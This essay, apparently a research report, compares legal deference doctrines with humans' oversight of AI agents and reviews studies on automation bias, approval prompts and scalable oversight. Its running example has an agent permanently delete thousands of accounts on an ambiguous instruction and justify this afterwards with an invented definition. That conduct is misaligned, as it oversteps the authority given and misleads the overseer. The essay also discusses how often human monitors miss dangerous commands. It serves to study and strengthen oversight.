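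AI agents also write instructions for themselves, such as plans and checklists. Suppose the agent wrote the migration checklist, which includes the line "remove stale accounts". It deletes 4,000 accounts, and when a customer complains, it says that "stale" has always included anyone who ignores the newsletter. The employee should check whether that definition is in the log from before the deletion. If it appears only after the complaint, the employee should give it no weight.

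This is the best of the legal tests for catching convenient readings. Caputo's 2025 paper describes a related rule that agencies must give their true reasons for an action, not plausible ones made up afterwards. The paper suggests requiring AI systems to give reasons too. An agent's log makes the timing easy to check, but it is harder to know whether the logged reasons determined what the agent did.

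The manager chose the words "clean up" and "old", so Kisor doesn't strictly cover them, but its conditions are still useful. The employee should read the whole email thread before deciding that the instruction is unclear. The condition about expertise also distinguishes the two readings, because choosing a sensible cutoff depends partly on order histories, which the agent understands well. Knowledge of databases doesn't help determine whether the manager wanted the accounts permanently deleted.

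### Clear permission for weighty powers

Under the *major questions doctrine*, Congress must clearly authorise an agency before the agency can decide a matter of great economic and political significance. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) repeats the reasoning from an earlier case about the EPA that Congress rarely grants extraordinary powers through "modest words" or "vague terms".

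"Clean up" is too modest a phrase to give the agent the power to permanently delete thousands of accounts. The employee should therefore refuse until someone with the authority to allow it has plainly said "delete". This is a question of permission, so it doesn't matter how likely the agent is to be right. Archiving the accounts would not need the same explicit approval.

The doctrine also offers a compromise between Anthropic's strict rule on permission and Tallinn and Ngo's reliance on context. A company could rely on context for small, reversible steps and apply the strict rule to major ones.

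It is hard to decide what counts as weighty. Barczewski observes that the Court has invoked the doctrine in a "seemingly ad hoc manner". A company can avoid much of this difficulty by listing weighty matters in advance, such as anything irreversible, any payment, and any change to more than a thousand accounts. Caputo's 2025 paper similarly suggests that, in AI governance, people might reserve certain decisions, such as those on critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI systems working under close human instruction.

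### Why the Court abandoned Chevron

*Loper Bright* arose because a federal agency wanted Atlantic herring boats to pay for the observers it required them to carry. The law was unclear about whether it could demand this, and two appeals courts deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court sent both cases back and overruled *Chevron*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law".

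Its most important argument for anyone overseeing an AI agent is that ambiguity is not the same as delegation. A law may be unclear because Congress never considered the question or could not answer it, and the majority thought that many or even most ambiguities were unintentional. A manager who types a one-line instruction between meetings has almost certainly not decided to let the agent choose between archiving and deleting. The agent may still be correct about what the manager wants, but the gap in the instruction doesn't authorize it to choose.

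The majority also thought the test unworkable, because judges could not agree on how unclear a law had to be before they deferred. Overseers would have the same trouble, and perhaps more, because one who doesn't know that "clean up" can mean three different operations will think the instruction is clear.

The government defended Chevron by arguing that agencies have expertise, that deferring to them keeps the law uniform across the country, and that policy choices belong with political actors. The majority replied that a court can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusion, and that applying a wrong reading uniformly has little value. The second reply also applies to AI, because a widely used model can misinterpret a phrase in the same way at thousands of companies.

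The majority also complained that agencies could keep changing their readings, but the evidence that they do is weak. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports that Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack tracked regulations that one important appeals court had upheld at Chevron's second step between 2004 and 2024, and found that agencies rarely reversed the reading afterwards. AI agents may be much less stable than agencies, since a company can replace the underlying model overnight.

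*Loper Bright* requires judges to find the best reading of a law themselves, but it leaves the agency two roles. Judges still give the agency's view respect under *Skidmore*, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. And sometimes the best reading of a law is that Congress gave the agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

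It is often hard to tell when a law gives an agency discretion without saying so. *The Gray Area* (Stephenson, 2026) proposes a test based on cases from the 1940s. In *Gray v. Powell*, the Supreme Court deferred to an agency on whether a railroad that had arrangements with several coal mines was a coal "producer". But the Court decided for itself whether the law's phrase "other disposal" covered deals in which nobody transferred ownership of the coal. Stephenson would let agencies draw the line when their job requires them to apply an imprecise term to particular cases. Courts would answer questions that they can settle by analysing the law's text and structure. Those questions often involve choosing between distinct alternatives.

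This distinction works well for the customer records, and it matches the earlier one between vague and ambiguous instructions. The agent can't clean up old records without deciding which ones are old, so it should have some freedom to choose a cutoff. Archiving and deleting are alternatives, and the employee shouldn't let the agent choose between them just because the manager's wording was loose. But the cutoff also becomes an important decision if the agent is going to delete every record older than it.

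The tests give these verdicts on the agent's plan.

| Test | "Clean up" means permanent deletion | "Old" means three years without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Skidmore | Accept only if the agent's work is persuasive | Probably accept, if the agent studied the order history |
| Chevron | Accept | Accept |
| Mead | No special deference; weigh it as under Skidmore | No special deference; weigh it as under Skidmore |
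| Kisor's conditions | No deference, because the question is outside the agent's expertise | Defer if the agent settled on this before acting |
| Major questions | Refuse without clear permission | Does not apply |
| Loper Bright | Refuse if archiving is the better reading | Accept if the manager left the cutoff to the agent |

Only Chevron allows the deletion merely because the instruction is ambiguous. A better argument from the agent could satisfy Skidmore, but the major questions doctrine requires a person's permission, however good the argument is. This requirement is a considerable advantage when the agent argues more fluently than the overseer.

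### How much the rules change decisions

Deference doctrine is a useful model only if it affects how judges decide cases. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined 1,558 agency readings that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied Chevron deference than when it did not, though part of that gap may exist because judges who already liked a reading were quicker to call the law ambiguous.

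*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, by James Goodwin and Federico Holm (Center for Progressive Reform, June 2026), covers 91 cases from the first 14 months after the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. It is the most detailed count so far.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled the question | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The law was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
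| The law gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court found the best reading, using Skidmore's factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court found the best reading without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

The fall from 71% to 57% is probably too large to be chance, which could move a figure based on 91 cases by about ten points either way. But the two sets of cases come from different years and involve different laws and presidents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from a group that supports *Loper Bright*, treats the same drop as the result the decision was meant to produce. Justice Department lawyers, who defend agencies in court, see less change. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* reports that one told a panel that agencies'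 win rates were "pretty consistent" with the past. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (January 2026) reports the department's view that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings, which could be true even with a rate of 57%.

Legal scholars also disagree about how much the decision will change. In Stephenson's survey of the literature, Cass Sunstein expects lower courts to strike down a meaningful number of readings that Chevron would have saved, while Adrian Vermeule thinks the decision may change much less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) suggested that courts might limit agencies' losses by finding more readily that statutes give agencies discretion. Agencies' 89% success rate in cases where courts found discretion shows how much depends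 on that finding, although a judge who agrees with the agency may also be more inclined to make it.

Skidmore's factors seem to have made almost no difference to who won. The comparison is rough, with only 15 cases, but it suggests that telling reviewers to give an expert's view "appropriate weight" may affect their explanations more than their decisions.

*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) also finds that agencies did not consistently win more often when the law became more deferential to them, either after 1937 or after *Chevron*. Stiglitz trained language models on cases that law students had labelled, then used the models to find and score disputes over agencies' readings of the law in about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. Agencies won 58% of the time on average in the appeals courts. Their success did not consistently rise even when Stiglitz compared the same judges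 before and after each change.

This doesn't prove that the rules had no effect. An agency that expects deference may adopt bolder readings, and could then win about as often as before even though courts are upholding bolder readings. Stiglitz says the study can't rule this out, though a model of agency behavior suggests that agencies would use only part of the extra freedom this way. An AI agent could show the same pattern if its training rewarded it for whatever reviewers approved. A steady approval rate would then not be evidence that its readings had stayed as cautious as before.

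Stiglitz suggests that judges defer to agencies because they don't have time to redo the agencies' work. A judge has between one and four clerks, usually recent law graduates, and siding with the agency takes less work in most cases. When judges care strongly about the result, they can usually find a way to reject the agency's reading under any rule. Stiglitz has not yet tested this explanation, but proposes doing so by looking at times when courts suddenly gained capacity, such as 1978, when Congress increased the number of appeals judges by about 35%.

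If the explanation is right, a company that tells its employees to use independent judgement but sends them 60 approval requests a day will mostly get deference. The company could test this more easily than Stiglitz can, by halving some employees' workload and seeing whether they catch more of the mistakes it has planted.

### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference is that a court can't ask Congress what it meant, while an employee can usually message the manager. Hundreds of legislators voted on the law, perhaps decades ago and for different reasons. Congress can rewrite the law, but it does so slowly and usually after the case is over. Courts therefore need elaborate rules for interpreting a law's silence. Because the employee can usually ask, the legal tests are most useful as a fallback, for when the manager is unreachable or when a mistake would do less harm than the interruption.

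The majority in *Loper Bright* also assumes that every law has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it. Kagan's dissent, as the majority describes it, holds that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a question unanswered. The dissent is a better guide here to everyday tasks. A manager may have no intention on the ambiguous point, as with the two phone numbers. Managers can also change their minds, and one who wanted an archive on Monday may want a deletion by Thursday.

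Independent judgement also suits courts better than it suits most overseers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chevron partly on the grounds that judges are trained to resolve unclear laws and agencies have no special skill at it. An employee who oversees an AI agent for a manager has no comparable training, and the agent may be better at reading a trade term or a long email thread. The employee is also still guessing what the manager wants, whereas a judge's reading settles what the law means for the parties. The Court's argument applies much better when the manager is the overseer.

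An agency's reading has usually had more scrutiny before it reaches a judge than an AI agent's has before it reaches an employee. The agency often has to publish a draft, consider objections and keep a record of its evidence. Its opponents then have good reason to look for mistakes. Stiglitz cites an internal EPA review which found that 80% of the agency's rules over ten years had ended in litigation, although later researchers have suggested a lower rate. The employee, by contrast, may hear only from the AI agent. The customers who are about to lose their accounts don't know about the plan, and the sales team may not either.

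Agencies also answer to elected officials, and more directly than they used to. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo's 2026 article describes. An AI agent doesn't answer to voters and can't lose a job. A company can stop using it, but that is weak accountability if nobody notices the mistake. *Chevron*'s argument from political accountability therefore doesn't support deferring to an AI agent, and its argument from delegation applies only when somebody has delegated the choice.

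The lessons that still apply are mostly those that don't require the overseer to be a skilled interpreter. An employee with no technical knowledge can ask whether the manager deliberately left a choice to the agent or just failed to mention it, insist on explicit authorization before an irreversible action, and check whether the agent's explanation predates any complaint. The Court also thought deference was perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned the extent of an agency's own authority, and an AI agent's reading of its own permissions deserves at least as much suspicion.

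Caputo's 2026 article proposes another check that non-experts could use, "deference to audit". It concerns government agencies that use AI, which reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025. A court would verify that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. Agencies would document how they tested and monitored each system, and a sufficiently important change to the model would require a new process.

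An employee could apply the same idea by asking whether anyone had tested the agent on similar migrations, and whether the company had changed the model since. That is much easier than judging the plan, and one audit can support many decisions. But like other tests of technical work, an audit would reveal little about what this manager wanted, unless the auditors had also asked managers what they meant.

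## Why people accept machine advice too readily

People often follow a machine's bad advice even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. This is a problem for the rules of deference that courts and philosophers propose, because those rules depend on overseers being able to reject advice when there is good reason to.

An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice. The employee would make one by approving a permanent deletion because the agent recommended it, even though an email in the same thread says the sales team still needs the accounts. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the plan lists five risks and leaves out finance's seven-year rule, the employee may not think to look for a sixth. Omissions may well be the bigger danger with ambiguous tasks, because agents rarely ask about constraints that nobody has mentioned.

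### Divided attention

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worried that people would rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. In the early experiments, people flew simulated flights or monitored gauges with the help of an aid that was usually right. Occasionally the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, or made a recommendation that they contradicted. People with the aid missed problems that people with only the gauges noticed, and some followed its wrong recommendations even with the correct readings in front of them.

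In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed these errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs looks less often at whatever a machine seems to be handling. This is a sensible use of limited attention while the machine works, but it makes the machine's failures easy to miss. An employee who approves plans between phone calls runs this risk.

Researchers have also found the bias in people with only one task, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. Rosbach and colleagues report that the difficulty of checking the machine's output may contribute in these cases.

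### How often people follow wrong advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand to control which ones were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

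Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

How often they caught a mistake depended heavily on what kind it was. They caught 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. A misread instruction is much more like a broken definition than a garbled digit. The employee would probably notice a plan that archives 40,000 accounts in a database of 5,000, but would find it harder to notice that the agent has counted everyone who orders through a distributor as inactive.

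Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate to look at. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or 7%, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side and an expert who had been right alone switched to that side. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake.

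The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so it understates how often experts who were initially right gave way when the AI was wrong. However, no group did the task twice without AI, and some experts would probably have changed their minds anyway. The AI was also useful overall. Without time pressure, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

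The results look much worse in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which counted only the cases where the advice was wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

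| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. A manager who judged them only on those cases could not tell which of them could cope without the AI.

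The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have affected the results, but the study can't show how much because every radiologist saw them. Beck and colleagues varied the start, giving some participants three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how participants judged the remaining seven.

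### What makes the bias stronger

People accept more machine advice when rejecting it takes more work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and missed more mistakes.

The results don't clearly support the researchers' view that this is a harmful shortcut. People who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and they were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%). Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the typing requirement had no clear effect on accuracy. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

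Whether that reluctance is harmful depends on how serious a missed mistake would be. If the company's approval form asks for a written reason only when the employee rejects a plan, it will push the employee towards approving both archiving and permanent deletion. It would make more sense to ask for a reason when the employee approves something irreversible.

People also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that people rely on AI more as the number of variables grows. Studies typically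 count twelve variables as highly complex, but a company's customer database may have hundreds.

Time pressure seemed to make mistakes larger in the pathology study, but not more frequent. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts switched from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their wrong estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive. The study offers firmer evidence that the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's when time was short.

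Beck and colleagues found that participants' attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. They had surveyed only 1,230 of the participants about AI and automation, a week before the task. Those who liked AI more missed more of its mistakes and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Still, the people who volunteer to supervise a company's new AI agent are probably those who like AI, and they may be poorly suited to the job.

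Confidence can also mislead people. The pathologists were more confident in their estimates with AI than without it, and those who felt most confident while using it relied on it most. An employee who feels confident after reading an agent's plan should not treat that confidence as evidence that they have checked it.

### Whether it helps to see the reasoning

Many AI systems show their reasoning, or a summary of it, alongside their answers. This could help an overseer find the step where an agent went wrong, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing.

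Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that text such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" makes a system look like something that thinks. That alone doesn't make people defer, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. But if they also believe that the system knows more than they do, they may take fluent reasoning as proof that its answer is sound, even though the written steps may not describe how the system reached it. In one study the paper cites, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

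The paper makes a conceptual argument, reports no experiment of its own, and acknowledges that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. It nevertheless strongly discourages asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports contrary evidence from a randomised experiment. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

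Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors to spot GPT-4's errors is doubtful. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its advice about 30% of the time, no better than the 25 to 31% among those who saw a bare diagnosis. Part of the reasoning's benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this, but there was no significant advantage in another, which kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

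The ranked lists did the most harm. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80% of the time, even though the list was supposed to make them consider alternatives. When an agent offers the employee "1. Delete, 2. Archive, 3. Merge", the employee may therefore give the alternatives less thought than the format suggests.

The experiment used an old model, and its participants were specialists who could judge the reasoning. Lack and colleagues cite other work in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. The customer records case fits this pattern fairly well. The employee can check a reason such as "the manager's email complains about duplicate letters" by opening the email, but a reason about database constraints may only sound impressive.

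### Experts doing their own work

Some studies find little or no automation bias. In their 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. In three other studies, experts did a realistic version of their own work, and the bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no bias also used experts doing their own kind of work.

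This is a good reason not to assume that professionals behave like people paid by the task. But in Dratsch's mammogram study, wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists. The survey also compares studies that differed in many other ways, such as task difficulty, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. It seems fair to expect less bias from experts on average, but not to rely on any particular expert to resist a wrong suggestion.

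An employee who oversees a database migration is probably more like the Mechanical Turk workers than the radiologists, except that the employee has a stake in the result.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on machines too little. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse in 1997, and distinguished it from misuse, which is relying on automation too much (described in Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Disuse often takes the form of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was more accurate than humans overall. For example, an employee who saw the agent archive the wrong accounts in March might block a good merge in June.

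In Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong figures at the start barely changed how often participants rejected later ones. Participants may not have noticed the early errors, in which case the errors couldn't have reduced their trust.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 doctors that tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis. A review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gives the median scores as 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model would have scored much higher by copying its answers than they did by combining them with their own judgement.

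This result shows that keeping a person in charge can lose much of a good system's benefit. It doesn't prove algorithm aversion, because the doctors may have asked the model poor questions or used it only on the cases they found hard.

People can trust a machine about the right amount on average and still rely on it badly. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should move about halfway towards honest, independent advice but actually move only about 30% of the way. The pathologists in their study moved roughly halfway towards the AI's estimates, which looks about right by that standard. However, they also moved towards its bad estimates, though less than towards its good ones. Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's may help people resist bad advice.

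### How people supervise agents in real use

In most of these experiments, people judged a single answer. But an agent takes many actions in a row, and the overseer can approve each one, stop the agent partway through, or let it run.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction from the user and the agent's next stop.)

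Anthropic thinks that experienced users now watch for trouble instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but someone who approves each action has less reason to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise once users stopped doing that, even if they paid no more attention than before. The experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product, presumably because it worked well for them. Interrupting nine per cent of turns is not much supervision unless users choose the right moments.

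Interrupting an agent also comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion, which may take less than a second. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, so a company could require approval for those without disturbing people very often.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude itself categorized the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

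An agent's questions are valuable because they direct the overseer's attention to a specific doubt. But an overseer who waits for them is open to errors of omission. An overseer who gets used to the agent asking about anything unclear will start to take its silence as a sign that the instruction was clear.

### What a high approval rate means

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. About 62% of users had at some point either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

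Even a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are careless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 approval prompts ask for something dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts. A reviewer who caught only one of the ten, and raised no false alarms, would approve 99.9%. Real users rejected more prompts than either reviewer, but they could still have missed every dangerous one. The only way to tell is to plant some dangerous requests and count how many of them people catch.

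In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task in a prepared environment, knowing it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

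People also added very little as a backup to the classifier. The classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If a company ran both checks, its catch rate would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would interrupt its staff all day.

These results should be read with caution. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Ziadeh and Knoche's survey suggests that people in that position review carelessly. Anthropic's announcement also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier blocked, so the trial measures only half of appropriate reliance. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the automatic check is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the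 dangerous commands still got through.

The testers scored low at least partly because they weren't paying enough attention. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats. A game is weak evidence, and its commands differed from those the testers saw, but the players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task. The players also made some of their errors because the prompts left out information they needed.

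People also pay more attention to some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may reject them to ask for small changes, but a plan is also much easier to compare with what the requester wanted. An employee who reads "permanently delete accounts with no orders for three years" can see how the agent interpreted the instruction, but may learn nothing from a prompt that shows one database command out of two hundred.

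So the high approval rate probably reflects both a fairly reliable agent and inattentive users. As the agent improves, mistakes become rarer, so people have less reason to look for them and miss a larger share of those that remain. In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less was reasonable if the agent needed less help, but it would still leave staff with less practice at noticing when the agent did need help.

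In the customer records case, an inattentive approval does little to reduce the expected loss. On the earlier figures, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong readings lowers the permanent deletion's expected loss from $5,000 to $4,320, before the cost of the review. Asking the manager costs $300. An automatic check might be better than the employee at blocking a deletion that nobody authorised, and Anthropic says that its classifier also compares actions with what the user intended. But the classifier can't account for a preference that the manager never expressed. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

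### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of this bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system.

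It is unclear how much awareness of automation bias will reduce it. If the bias comes from divided attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, an employee who knows about it will still have 60 requests to get through by the end of the day. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A company can change all of these, for example by sending fewer requests, showing the agent's reading of the task before the details of its plan, and recording who approved what. Article 14's requirements on design may therefore do more good than its requirement on awareness.

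None of this applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, an agent that tidies customer records would probably fall outside Article 14, because the high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

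## Whether non-experts can do better than simply deferring

An employee who approves every plan the agent proposes is right exactly as often as the agent. Supervision is hardly worth the employee's time unless it beats that rate. This is harder because people tend to accept machine advice whether it is good or bad. Researchers have mostly studied the problem with exam-style questions, because an answer key makes it easy to tell whether the person, the model or the two together did best.

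### The sandwiching proposal

Most of this work follows a proposal in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It contained more knowledge about illness than most people have, but it tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Someone with less medical knowledge than the model can't easily get its best advice, or tell whether they have succeeded. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on cases like this before AI systems outperform nearly everyone at almost all tasks.

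Such practice is hard to score, because if nobody knows more than the model, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Cotra suggested choosing tasks where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and looking for a method that lets the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people who speak only English could supervise a model that translates into French, and fluent speakers of both languages would judge the result. The experts must not help before then, and Cotra agreed in the comments under the post that researchers should keep even the experts' data out of the training.

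*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a full programme of sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, changing their approach as often as they like until they are convinced that it does. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The goal is a method that non-experts can use correctly the first time, because with a sufficiently capable system there will be no experts to correct them.

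In the customer-records case, the employee would question the agent until satisfied that it had understood "clean up", and the manager would reveal what the phrase meant only afterwards. Without the manager's answer, nobody would learn whether the employee was right. The company could try a different way of questioning the agent on the next batch of tasks.

### An encouraging first result

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified version of the experiment in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The model was far weaker than today's. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level, and the rest came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.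 All questions had four possible answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, in its best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone in its best setting, on both MMLU and QuALITY. They also described techniques that sound like real supervision. On MMLU, some asked the model whether each possible answer was true or false, one at a time, and cleared the conversation between questions so that it couldn't just stay consistent with its earlier answers. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation from the story and then looked it up in the text.

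The experiment was small, with five people on each test and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high without the model's help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This fits the design, since a participant who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert, but it removes the people who had the least to gain from that help.

The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model, whereas an employee who approves a deletion may not find out for months whether it was right. But the feedback doesn't seem to have helped much, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

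More worryingly, their confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. The vote's confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Accepting the permanent deletion in the earlier example made sense only if the chance that the agent was right exceeded 99.4%, so four people all feeling certain would not have been good enough evidence.

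### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

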